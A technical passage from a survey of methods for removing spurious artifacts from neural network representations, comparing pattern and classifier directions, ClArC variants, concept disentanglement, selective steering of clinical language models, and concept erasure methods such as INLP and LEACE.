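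Averaging removes only what is unrelated to the artifact label, so the estimated direction depends on which examples are used. If every image with the artifact shows a melanoma and the clean images show all kinds of lesions, $z^+ - z^-$ also contains the difference between melanomas and other lesions. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this by taking both groups from the affected class.

In the previous section's small classifier, the artifact adds (1.2, 1.6) to class 1, whose clean mean is (1, 0). Estimating the direction from class 1 alone gives exactly (1.2, 1.6). If the clean examples are drawn equally from both classes, their mean is (0, 0) and the estimate becomes (2.2, 1.6). Although this estimate has a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction, projecting it out leaves 29% of the artifact's shift in place and shrinks the distance between the class means from 2 to 1.18. Projecting out the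 correct direction would have left a distance of 1.6.

### Measuring alignment

When researchers can insert the artifact themselves, they can check the estimated direction $v$. They take a clean image $x$, add the artifact to get $\tilde x$, and record the change in activations, $\Delta a(x) = a(\tilde x) - a(x)$. The overall alignment is the cosine between $v$ and the average of these changes. The sample-wise alignment is the average of the cosines between $v$ and each image's change, so it is usually lower. Some images barely change, for instance when a black timestamp is placed on a dark background.

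On VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found overall alignments above 0.9 for pattern directions and below 0.6 for directions from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression. Pattern directions have an advantage in this test because, when the artifact is inserted into randomly chosen images of one class, the difference between group means estimates the average change for that class, which is close to what the test measures. The result is still relevant to correction, which aims to suppress the change that the artifact causes. But it doesn't show that pattern directions are equally accurate for natural artifacts, which aren't assigned to images at random.

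Heatmaps are a poor substitute for the test. Dreyer and colleagues drew heatmaps of $v\cdot a(x)$ for timestamps, brightness and hidden bits, and saw no clear difference between the kinds of direction, even though their alignments differed greatly.

A direction that detects the artifact accurately does not necessarily remove it well. Pahde and colleagues compared SVM directions with pattern directions in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on three datasets. They found that SVM directions better separated images with and without the artifact, but pattern directions aligned better with the change the artifact caused, which usually makes them the better choice for removing it.

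In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of direction on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird images, with a green box as the artifact. They also tested artifacts from the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion photographs. They estimated each direction once from pairs of images that differed only in the inserted artifact and once from ordinary images in the dataset. The table gives sample-wise alignments.

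| Artifact and network | Pattern, paired images | SVM, paired images | Pattern, ordinary images | SVM, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, ResNet-18 | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Green box, VGG-16 | 0.779 | 0.132 | 0.345 | 0.119 |
| Light reflection, VGG-16 | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
| Light reflection, EfficientNet | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Band-aid, EfficientNet | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |
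| Skin marker, EfficientNet | 0.440 | 0.088 | −0.012 | 0.056 |

The pattern direction was far better in every case that used paired images, but it sometimes failed with ordinary images. For band-aids and skin markers on EfficientNet, it was almost at right angles to the measured change, so projecting it out would have removed almost none of the artifact. One likely reason is the choice of clean examples. For the ordinary skin images, Bareeva and colleagues describe drawing these examples from the artifact-free images in general, without restricting them to the classes in which the artifact occurs.

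Even pairs aren't perfect, because the green box hides the beak in some pictures, and the change in activations then includes the loss of the beak. Using many pairs reduces this problem, as long as the box doesn't keep hiding the same part.

### What a misaligned direction does to each correction

In the contrast example, suppose a developer uses the classifier direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. P-ClArC sets the difference between the two activations to its clean value of zero. Clean images stay at $(n, n)$, but an image with the artifact moves from $(1+n, n)$ to $(0.5+n, 0.5+n)$. This shifts half of the artifact's effect into the second activation, so a head that uses only that activation would start responding to the artifact after the correction.

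RR-ClArC penalises the gradient along the same direction, so any head with two equal weights has zero penalty, even though it responds to the artifact at full strength. A-ClArC makes the difference between the two activations the same for every training example, but their sum is still higher on average when the artifact is present, so fine-tuning can still use the sum. With the pattern direction $(1, 0)$, all three methods would target the first activation, which is the only one the artifact affects.

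As with entangled concepts, a projection leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the artifact's shift, but here $c$ is the cosine between the estimated and the true direction. This fraction is 44% for a cosine of 0.9, 80% for 0.6 and more than 99% for 0.1. The effect of the remaining shift on predictions depends on the head. For a linear head whose weights point along the artifact's true direction, a fraction $1-c^2$ of the original effect remains, which is 19%, 64% and 99% for the same cosines.

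Experiments with RR-ClArC mostly support this. Dreyer and colleagues found that pattern directions gave VGG-16 the highest biased accuracy for all three inserted artifacts. Pahde and colleagues repeated the test with more networks, using brightened hand X-rays, timestamps on 1% of the melanomas, and real band-aids. In the table, "best classifier" means the best of the four regression-based directions in that row.

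| Network and artifact | Biased accuracy, no correction | Biased accuracy, best classifier | Biased accuracy, pattern | Clean accuracy, no correction | Clean accuracy, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% | 76% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% | 84% | 76% |
| EfficientNet, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 74% |
| EfficientNet, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
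| EfficientNet, band-aid | 82% | 82% | 79% | 87% | 84% |

On EfficientNet, the classifier directions barely changed biased accuracy, while the pattern direction raised it by 15 points for brightness and 6 for timestamps. The exception is ResNet-18 on brightened X-rays, where Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may be correlated with the artifact direction. For band-aids there was little to correct, and the pattern direction slightly reduced both accuracies.

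A better direction doesn't prevent collateral damage. ResNet-18 still lost 8 points on clean images in the timestamp experiment. But a worse direction can also cause damage. On VGG-16 with brightened X-rays, clean accuracy was 78% both without a correction and with the pattern direction, but 69% with the SVM direction. We would expect such a loss if the penalty suppressed something other than the artifact.

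The same error distorts the TCAV score. In the contrast example, a head with weights $(0, 1)$ ignores the artifact but has a negative slope along $(1, -1)$, so TCAV would indicate that the artifact always lowers the head's output. A head with weights $(1, 1)$ responds to the artifact but has no slope along that direction.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on a version of FunnyBirds with ten classes, each defined by a single body part while all other parts were random. The networks had to use the defining parts, so the scores should be far from 0.5. The scores were exactly 0 or 1 with pattern directions on VGG-16 and EfficientNet, but classifier directions missed some of the dependence. Every kind of direction gave the right result on ResNet-18.

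Pahde and colleagues computed TCAV for the corrected networks along the measured change $\Delta a(x)$ instead of the direction used in training. For EfficientNet on brightened X-rays, correction with the pattern direction reduced the TCAV score's distance from 0.5 only from 0.46 to 0.37, so the artifact still pushed the output the same way in most images.

### Directions that follow correlated features

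The pattern direction cancels noise unrelated to the artifact, but not features that tend to occur with the artifact. If surgeons mostly mark large lesions, the difference between marked and unmarked melanomas includes lesion size, so a correction will also suppress some of the information about size.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied how common this problem is. They estimated directions for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, in a ResNet-50. For each object they trained a classifier on 50 images with it and 50 without, then collected images that this classifier wrongly accepted as containing the object. They trained a second classifier to recognise these false positives, so its training data contained no examples of the object. It still detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing.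 The average cosine between the two classifiers' directions was 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

Some of this similarity comes from the selection, because the false positives are by definition images that score highly along the original direction. Some false positives may also contain real features of the concept, as a van does for "car". Changing the backgrounds avoids both problems. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues placed the objects in front of random backgrounds, the ordinary classifiers' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Images generated to match the "car" direction contained road and vegetation, and the "building" direction responded to the upper corners of images, possibly because they show sky.

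Pattern directions did no better on this test, with a fall from 80.4% to 53.5%. They also stopped improving as the number of examples grew. If 99 of 100 images with a concept share some other feature, the one exception hardly changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest this could help in correcting models, because a pattern direction also captures the features that occur with the concept. Removing those features helps if they are also artifacts, such as a ruler beside the ink, but does harm if they are valid.

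These results concern objects in one network, so they don't give an error rate for timestamps or hospital tags. They are still a reason for developers to prefer paired images when they can insert the artifact, since everything else in the picture then stays the same. Otherwise, developers can choose clean examples that resemble the artifact examples in every other respect. Training the direction to match outlines of the object also helped, raising accuracy on random backgrounds to 59.0%, but it requires object masks, which the ClArC methods were meant to avoid.

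### Looking for directions without artifact labels

All these estimates require labelled examples of a known artifact. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for candidate directions using only class labels and the network's mistakes.

For each class, they cut patches from images that the network assigns to it and collect the patches' activations in a matrix $A$. They then approximate it by $A \approx UW^\top$, where no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative. Each column of $W$ is a candidate concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. To find out which candidates the network misuses, they take a misclassified image and move its activation one step in the direction that lowers the loss:

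$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L .$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss and $d$ is the step size. They then check which concepts the step has switched on or off. Suppose the network misclassifies a waterbird photographed on land as a landbird. The bird's features are already in the image, so a step towards the right answer should mostly add water. If the network misclassifies a landbird photographed on water as a waterbird, the step should remove the water. A concept's bias score is the average of two net rates: how often the step adds the concept to images that the network wrongly excluded from the class, and how often it removes the concept from images that the network wrongly included.

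On Waterbirds, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, concepts scoring above 0.55 consisted mostly of background. Their average correlation with the background label was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other pairs of concept and label. On CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender, the corresponding averages were 0.16 and 0.12, and no concept had a correlation with gender above 0.4. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts still raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 10.4 points on CelebA and 17.9 on Waterbirds, without retraining. The method may therefore find directions that affect the network's predictions without finding the artifact a person had in mind.

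The method still needs human judgement. Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 using datasets with known artifacts. On coloured digits, they report only that no concept in an unbiased network scored above 0.7, so a harmless concept could still exceed the 0.55 threshold. The method also needs enough mistakes to learn from, and a validation set may contain few if the artifact almost always matches the class. Because no entry of a concept can be negative, a single concept can represent only increases in activation, not an artifact that works by hiding something.

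### Errors in input masks

RRR needs no direction, so it avoids these errors when someone draws the masks by hand or inserts the artifact at a known position. For natural artifacts, however, researchers often derive the masks from a direction, as Dreyer and colleagues did for the collars. With SVM and ridge directions, some heatmaps also highlighted the background, and a mask based on them would have penalised the wrong pixels. If the threshold that turns a heatmap into a mask is too high, part of the collar stays outside the mask and the network can keep using it. If the threshold is too low, the mask covers valid features such as hair.

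Bareeva and colleagues used SVM heatmaps to locate band-aids, skin markers and reflections, and discarded by hand the heatmaps that highlighted unrelated regions. They used the remaining heatmaps to cut out the artifacts and paste them into clean images. They estimated new directions from these images and, for reflections, also used them to build the biased test set. If the heatmaps miss the faint edge of a reflection, the pasted copies will lack that edge too. The correction may then fail to suppress the edge, and testing on these images can't detect the failure.

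## Correcting only some classes or some images

Suppressing an artifact direction can be a mistake in some images, even when the direction is estimated accurately, because a feature that is an artifact for one class may be evidence for another. In the ImageNet experiment of Dreyer and colleagues, the networks had learned to associate a timestamp with "tench", a freshwater fish. Printed digits are irrelevant to identifying a fish, but they are good evidence of a digital clock.

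To find out which other classes a correction might affect, Dreyer and colleagues compared each class's scores on a set of images without timestamps and a set with a timestamp in every image. For each network, they selected the 20 classes whose scores the timestamp raised most. For VGG-16, these included "web site", "scoreboard", "cash machine" and "digital clock", where text or digits are normal, but also "bathing cap", "nematode" and "brassiere". A higher score shows only that the network responds to the timestamp, so some of these responses may themselves be shortcuts.

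Dreyer and colleagues then compared the change in clean accuracy for the selected classes with the change for other classes. On VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly lowered accuracy on the selected classes, while RRR and RR-ClArC, which penalised only the gradient for "tench", preserved it. When RR-ClArC penalised the gradients for all classes, it lowered accuracy about as much as A-ClArC and P-ClArC did, so restricting the penalty to "tench" protected these related classes.

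This kind of damage barely changes overall accuracy. Twenty classes are 2% of ImageNet's 1,000, so a loss of 10 points in each would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's overall clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

EfficientNet showed the same pattern as VGG-16, but on ResNet-18, P-ClArC raised accuracy on the selected classes. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this increase to images where the projection adds the artifact direction instead of removing it, which can help the network recognise classes that depend on similar features.

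A penalty restricted to one class leaves the network's use of digits for the other classes in place, both legitimate uses and any misuse. After the correction for "tench", a timestamp no longer makes a photograph of a dog look like a tench, but it still raises the score for "web site". A correction for a whole class also can't distinguish the digits on a clock from digits in the corner of a photograph. Distinguishing them requires a decision about each image.

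### A projection with a condition

Bareeva and colleagues make that decision with R-ClArC. For each image $x$, a function $r(x)$ returns the set of artifacts to suppress. If the set is empty, the latent activation passes to the head unchanged. Otherwise, P-ClArC's projection removes the artifacts in the set:

$$h_r(a(x)) = \begin{cases} h\big(a(x),\, r(x)\big) & \text{if } r(x) \neq \emptyset,\\ a(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

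Their example is a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, so suppressing it everywhere could make the network mistake zebras for horses. A correction that applies only when the network predicts "horse" and the image contains a hurdle would not affect how it classifies zebras.

The class condition requires a list $R_c$, for each artifact $c$, of the classes that the artifact is associated with. If $\hat y(x)$ is the uncorrected prediction, then

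$$r(x) = \{c : \hat y(x) \in R_c\}.$$

The artifact condition uses a detector $t_c$ for each artifact, which returns 1 if the artifact is present:

$$r(x) = \{c : t_c(x) = 1\}.$$

Bareeva and colleagues also tested a combination that requires both conditions. The class condition needs no detector, but the head has to run once to get a prediction and again after any projection.

The detectors were linear SVMs trained on the same hidden layer, while the projections used pattern directions from paired images. This fits the earlier finding that SVM directions are better for detecting an artifact and pattern directions are better for removing it.

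They also propose finer conditions, such as correcting only when an attribution method finds the artifact relevant to the prediction or when an expert asks for it, but do not test them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* points out that relevance scores are specific to a class, so they can help distinguish classes where a concept is an artifact from those where it is valid.

### How far clean images vary along the artifact direction

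P-ClArC would need no condition if all clean images had the same component along $v$. To test whether they do, Bareeva and colleagues computed $v\cdot a(x)$ in ResNet-18 for 500 randomly chosen clean images and for all images with the artifact.

One test used the computer-generated FunnyBirds images with a green box as the artifact. The researchers had added the box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1, creating a backdoor. Clean images varied considerably along the box direction, with noticeably higher values for class 1 birds, so projecting out that direction moves clean class 1 birds towards class 0. The box and class 1 birds may share a direction because the network had learned to give the same answer for both.

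In the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, the artifact was a bright reflection from the lamp. Clean images again varied along the reflection direction, and those with the highest values showed pale skin or white patches, which could matter for a diagnosis. The directions for reflections, band-aids and skin markers were also not at right angles to the mean feature directions of the diagnoses.

### Green boxes

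The table shows results for the green box, with accuracy on clean images first and on images with the box second, in percent.

| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 / 12.1 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| P-ClArC | 40.1 / 100.0 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 3.0 |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 40.1 / 100.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| R-ClArC, artifact condition | 97.6 / 97.0 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 3.0 |
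| R-ClArC, both conditions | 97.6 / 97.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

On ResNet-18, the artifact condition seems to solve the problem, with 97.6% accuracy on clean images compared with 40.1% for P-ClArC. P-ClArC's projection apparently made ResNet-18 and VGG-16 each assign every image to a single class. The test set had 100 birds of each class, and the accuracies imply that 33 of them, all from class 0, had a box. This leaves 67 clean images of class 0 and 100 of class 1. A network that assigned class 0 to every image would get 67 of the 167 clean images right, or 40.1%, and all 33 images with the box. These are exactly P-ClArC's results on ResNet-18. Its results on VGG-16, 59.9% on clean images and 0% on images with the box, are what a network would get by assigning class 1 to every image.

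This also explains why the class condition failed. It applied the projection whenever the network predicted class 1. On ResNet-18, the projection changed every such prediction to class 0. On VGG-16, it changed none of them, so accuracy on images with the box stayed at 27.3%. The box's share of the heatmaps still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, another case in which the heatmaps improved but the predictions did not.

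The success on ResNet-18 is less impressive if the projection always leads to class 0, because the artifact condition then amounts to predicting class 0 whenever the detector finds a box. That prediction was correct for all 33 test images with a box, but a class 1 bird next to a box would probably be misclassified. On VGG-16, where the projection leads to class 1, the same condition reduced accuracy on images with the box to 3.0%.

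The reference point may have contributed to the collapse on ResNet-18. Bareeva and colleagues used class 0 birds as the clean examples, so the projection gave every image the artifact component of an average class 0 bird. The small classifier with two activations failed in the same way when its reference point came from only one class. The reference point can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions on VGG-16 went to the other class.

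### Ten artifacts at once

When a network relies on several artifacts, projecting them out one after another works only if their directions are at right angles. Suppose $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and both reference values are zero. The activation $(0, 1)$ has no component along $v_1$. Removing its component along $v_2$ gives $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which has a component of $-0.48$ along $v_1$.

Bareeva and colleagues therefore remove all the directions in one step. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions of the $k$ artifacts in question, and let $z$ be the mean activation of examples that contain none of them. The corrected activation $p$ should be as close as possible to $a$ while matching $z$ along every artifact direction, so $V^\top(p - z) = 0$. The smallest such change uses only the artifact directions, so $p = a - V\lambda$ for some list of $k$ numbers $\lambda$. Inserting this into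 the condition gives $V^\top V\lambda = V^\top(a - z)$, and hence

$$h(a) = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z).$$

For a single artifact, $V^\top V = 1$ and the formula reduces to the P-ClArC map. The inverse exists only if no artifact direction is a linear combination of the others.

Removing each additional artifact also removes another dimension that a valid feature may need. In Bareeva and colleagues' three-dimensional example, clean class 1 points are centred on (0, 8, 0) and class 2 points on (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur only in class 1, with centres at (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). Removing both artifact directions, measured from the clean class 1 mean, moves the centre of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7). This eliminates the difference between the class centres in the second coordinate, where it had been largest. As a result, many class 2 points crossed the network's decision boundary.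 Both versions of R-ClArC avoided this. The class-conditional version left points unchanged if the network had assigned them to class 2, and the artifact-conditional version moved only points in which a detector had found an artifact.

For a larger test, Bareeva and colleagues generated ten classes of birds and ten background objects. Half of the class 0 training images contained one to ten of these objects, and no other class had any of them. Every image had at least ten background objects in total, so the number of objects did not indicate the class.

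Suppressing all ten artifacts cut ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. VGG-16 fell from 91.8% to 4.6% and EfficientNet from 86.6% to 10.7%. Removing ten random directions from a layer with 512 activations would take away only about 2% of a typical vector's squared length, so the number of directions alone can't explain these drops. The artifact directions were related to the classes. On EfficientNet, Bareeva and colleagues calculated the cosine between each artifact direction and each class's mean feature direction. Of these 100 cosines, 36 were at least 0.5 in absolute value, and one reached 0.90.

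With the class condition, clean accuracy on ResNet-18 returned to 93.3%, but this doesn't show that the projection had stopped doing harm. P-ClArC's scores on this network again match those of a classifier that assigns class 0 to everything. The class condition applies the projection only to images already predicted as class 0, so their predictions stay the same. The test images also had the artifacts only next to class 0 birds, so the experiment didn't test whether the network would still mistake another bird for class 0 because of an object in the background.

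Average accuracy can hide a large loss on one class, as it did for EfficientNet. With the class condition, its clean accuracy was 83.4%, only 3.2 points below the uncorrected network's, but its accuracy on class 0 birds with artifacts fell from 97.0% to 0%. The 3.2-point drop is about 30 images, nearly the number of clean class 0 birds in the test set, so the correction seems to have made the network almost unable to recognise class 0.

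Other researchers have found similar damage within the affected class. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), P-ClArC reduced the accuracy gap between clean images of that class and images with the artifact from 5.6 points to 0.2, but it also reduced accuracy on the clean images from 94.4% to 16.9%. A class condition protects the other classes from such a projection, but not the images that the network assigns to the affected class.

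### Skin lesions and missed triggers

The skin-lesion experiment is a better test of R-ClArC because Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection into test images of every diagnosis. The class condition linked band-aids to moles, reflections to benign keratosis (a harmless growth), and skin markers to both. The table gives accuracy on the original clean images, then on images with a pasted reflection.

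| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| R-ClArC, artifact condition | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

R-ClArC largely prevented the loss of accuracy on clean images. On ResNet-18, P-ClArC cut clean accuracy from 83.3% to 61.0%, while R-ClArC with the artifact condition kept it at 83.0%. The class condition raised accuracy on images with reflections by 7.8 to 27.6 points. The artifact condition did less well on these images. On ResNet-18 it was worse than no correction, although Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently outperformed the uncorrected networks on them.

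On VGG-16, plain P-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with reflections, 56.8% compared with 47.7% for R-ClArC with the class condition. Every image in that test contained the artifact, so leaving some uncorrected had no benefit. But accuracy overstates how well P-ClArC did, because a network that classified every lesion as a mole would score about 52%. R-ClArC with the class condition had the higher F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each diagnosis and then averages over the diagnoses. It scored 32.1, compared with 24.3 for P-ClArC.

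The artifact condition should have applied to every image with a reflection, but its accuracy of 27.6% on VGG-16 is much closer to the uncorrected 20.1% than to P-ClArC's 56.8%. If missed detections alone explained the gap to P-ClArC, the detector would have found the reflection in only about a fifth of the images. This estimate is rough because P-ClArC also removed the directions for band-aids and skin markers. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the cases where P-ClArC did better to inaccurate triggers.

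On held-out training images, the reflection detector for VGG-16 was 93.4% accurate. However, the data could contain up to five clean images for each one with the artifact. At that ratio, the detector could have missed up to 40% of the reflections, and one that never found any would still be 83.3% accurate. The pasted reflections may also have looked different from the natural ones used for training. A developer therefore needs to know both the detector's miss rate and its false-alarm rate, since missed artifacts leave the original fault in place and false alarms cause the projection to be applied to clean images.

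A trigger also removes P-ClArC's guarantee that moving an activation along $v$ never changes the output. With the artifact condition, a movement that sets off the detector can change the output a great deal. Suppose a linear head has a weight of 1.4 along $v$, the reference value is 0, and the detector responds to any component above 1. An image with a component of 0.99 keeps 1.39 points of unjustified score, while an image with 1.01 keeps none, so a faint artifact can have more influence than an obvious one.

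Even when the trigger works, the projection can harm the classification of the image it is applied to. On the original ISIC images with natural artifacts, P-ClArC reduced EfficientNet's accuracy from 83.9% to 60.7%, and R-ClArC did no better, with accuracies between 58.9% and 60.7%. Some of this drop may be the intended loss of a shortcut, since the artifacts usually indicate the correct diagnosis. The accuracies are consistent with a set of only 56 images, in which each image changes accuracy by 1.8 points. Delzer and Bender left R-ClArC out of their 2026 replication because it was too recent, so their study doesn't independently check it.

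### Separating the directions

Another approach is to change the directions so that suppressing an artifact affects fewer valid concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimate the directions of many concepts together and penalise any overlap between them. If the rows of $C$ are the directions, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2 .$$

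The first term is the usual loss for estimating pattern directions. The second is the sum of the squared overlaps between different concepts, plus a term that keeps each direction close to length 1. A developer can give extra weight to chosen pairs of concepts, such as an artifact and the valid concept it is most likely to damage. If $\alpha$ is too large, the directions become perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts.

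On CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes, the original directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were very similar. After at most 300 epochs of optimisation, the directions were nearly perpendicular and still detected their concepts almost as well as before. Erogullari and colleagues report that removing an artifact along its new direction had less effect on related concepts.

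Whether such a direction also removes the whole artifact depends on why the original directions overlapped. If they overlapped only because the concepts often occurred in the same photographs, separating them corrects an error in the estimate. But if the artifact changes activations along a direction that a valid concept uses, projecting out a direction perpendicular to the valid one leaves part of the artifact behind. In the small classifier, the artifact lay along (0.6, 0.8) and the valid difference along (1, 0). Projecting out (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the valid difference, leaves 60% of the artifact's shift. With zero as the reference value, the original head then classifies only 67.2% of the biased examples correctly. Measuring detection accuracy is not enough to tell these two cases apart, because a direction can detect an artifact well without matching the change it causes.

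The method also needs labels for the concepts it is meant to protect, while P-ClArC needs them only for the artifact.

### Deciding document by document

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner present a method for deciding when to correct a prediction without knowing what the artifact is. They tested it on language models that read hospital discharge summaries and answer whether the patient has a given disease. They chose 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis, and changed only the word for the patient's gender in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the answer about gout for 9.7% of documents and the answer about high blood pressure for 53.5%.

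The method reads the scores for "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers, by passing each layer's activations directly to the network's output step. The margin $m$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Let $m_e$ be the margin at an early layer, chosen separately for each document, and $m_l$ the margin at the last layer. The correction $e$ follows these rules:

- If $m_e$ and $m_l$ have opposite signs, $e = 0$ and the answer stays as it is.
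- If they have the same sign and $|m_l| - |m_e|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then $e = m_e$, which strengthens the answer favoured by the early layer.
- If they have the same sign but the margin has not grown by more than $\tau$, then $e = -\max(m_e, 0)$, which weakens an early "yes" but leaves an early "no" alone.

The method adds $\alpha e$ to the score for "yes" and subtracts it from the score for "no", so the margin changes by $2\alpha e$. For example, with $m_e = 0.6$, $m_l = 1.5$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the margin has grown by 0.9 and the correction raises it by another 0.6. Strengthening an answer can fix errors because, in most wrong predictions with a growing margin, the layers favoured the right answer but the model generated a different one.

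On the 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Because right answers were far more common, that was roughly 400 answers corrected and 200 made wrong. The share of documents for which the gender word changed the answer fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure.

When Sakib and colleagues applied the correction to every document instead of only selected ones, it spoiled 6.4% of correct "yes" answers, up from 0.1%. Shifting all answers by the same amount did more harm than good at every strength they tried, in either direction. The selective method also corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed, but only 4.9% of those that remained. Pushing every wrong answer towards the right one by a fixed amount corrected both kinds at nearly equal rates, so the difference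 isn't just because errors involving gender are easier to reverse.

Unlike R-ClArC, this method doesn't remove anything from the hidden representation, and it can't check whether gender caused a particular answer. For five of the 16 diseases, it introduced more errors than it corrected. The results were worst for venous insufficiency and hypertriglyceridemia (high levels of certain blood fats), where the answers also became more dependent on the gender word.

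## Erasing a concept from representations while keeping the task

The corrections described so far try to stop a network from responding to an artifact. Another line of research, mostly on language models, has the stricter goal of changing the latent activations at a chosen layer so that no classifier can recover the concept from them. The concept is often a person's gender, which a program that screens job applications shouldn't take into account. If the concept can't be recovered from these activations, later layers can't use it either. However, the best-known methods guarantee only that linear classifiers can't recover the concept, so it can still affect the network's predictions.

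### Removing one probe after another

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). As Holstege and colleagues summarise it, the method repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Call its weight vector $w$.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors at right angles to $w$, by replacing $a$ with $a - \frac{w\cdot a}{w\cdot w}\,w$. This classifier now gives every input the same score.

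The loop ends when a newly trained classifier can no longer predict the concept. If the concept is either present or absent, each round removes one direction.

One round of projection is often not enough. In the earlier contrast example, where the artifact moves an image from $(n, n)$ to $(1+n, n)$, projecting out the best classifier's direction only moves the image with the artifact to $(0.5+n, 0.5+n)$. If $n$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a new classifier can still identify the artifact about 60% of the time from the sum of the activations. INLP therefore removes the sum too, which erases the whole two-dimensional representation.

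A single projection would have been enough. The difference between the two group means is $p = (1, 0)$, and projecting it out leaves the second activation, which contains the contrast but not the artifact. Holstege and colleagues note that projecting out the mean difference always linearly erases a two-valued concept. P-ClArC with a pattern direction is the same projection with a reference point added, so it also linearly erases the concept on the examples used to estimate the direction.

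### When the probe relies on the task's own features

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) criticised the reliance on probes. Holstege and colleagues cite them among several groups who found that concept removal also removes information the task needs. This happens because a probe learns only to predict the concept, so it will use any feature that helps, including features of the class.

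This can happen even if the layer keeps the two kinds of feature separate. Suppose the first activation is 1 with the artifact and −1 without it, and the second is 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 added to each. The classes are equally common, and in 90% of the training images the artifact agrees with the class (it is present in class 1 or absent in class 0).

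A least-squares probe for the artifact gives the class feature 59% as much weight as the artifact feature, because the class helps predict the artifact. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves 51% of the artifact's shift in place and shrinks the difference between the classes by 14%. A new probe can still predict the artifact from what remains, so INLP runs again and removes the last dimension, along with all the layer's remaining information about the class, and the network can no longer do the task. If the developer stops after one round instead, the network can keep using the artifact.

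### The smallest change that erases a concept

Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced the loop with a formula, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). Its condition for linear erasure is that every activation has zero covariance with the concept. For a two-valued concept, this means the mean activation is the same whether or not the concept is present. Many maps meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that minimizes the average squared distance between the old and new activations.

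Let $\mu$ be the mean of all activations, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix and $t$ the concept label. The map is

$$r(a) = \mu + W^{+}\,Q\,W\,(a-\mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+},$$

where $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. Multiplying by $W$ is called whitening. It stretches the cloud of activations along directions where they vary little and compresses it where they vary a lot, until the variance is 1 in every direction. $Q$ then projects out the whitened covariance with the concept, $W\,\mathrm{cov}(a, t)$, and $W^{+}$ reverses the stretching.

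With a two-valued concept and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(a) = a - \frac{w\cdot(a-\mu)}{w\cdot p}\,p, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}p,$$

where $p$ is again the difference between the group means. LEACE thus measures how much of the concept an activation contains along the least-squares classifier's direction $w$, but makes the change along the pattern direction $p$. This fits the strengths that Pahde and colleagues found for the two directions in image networks.

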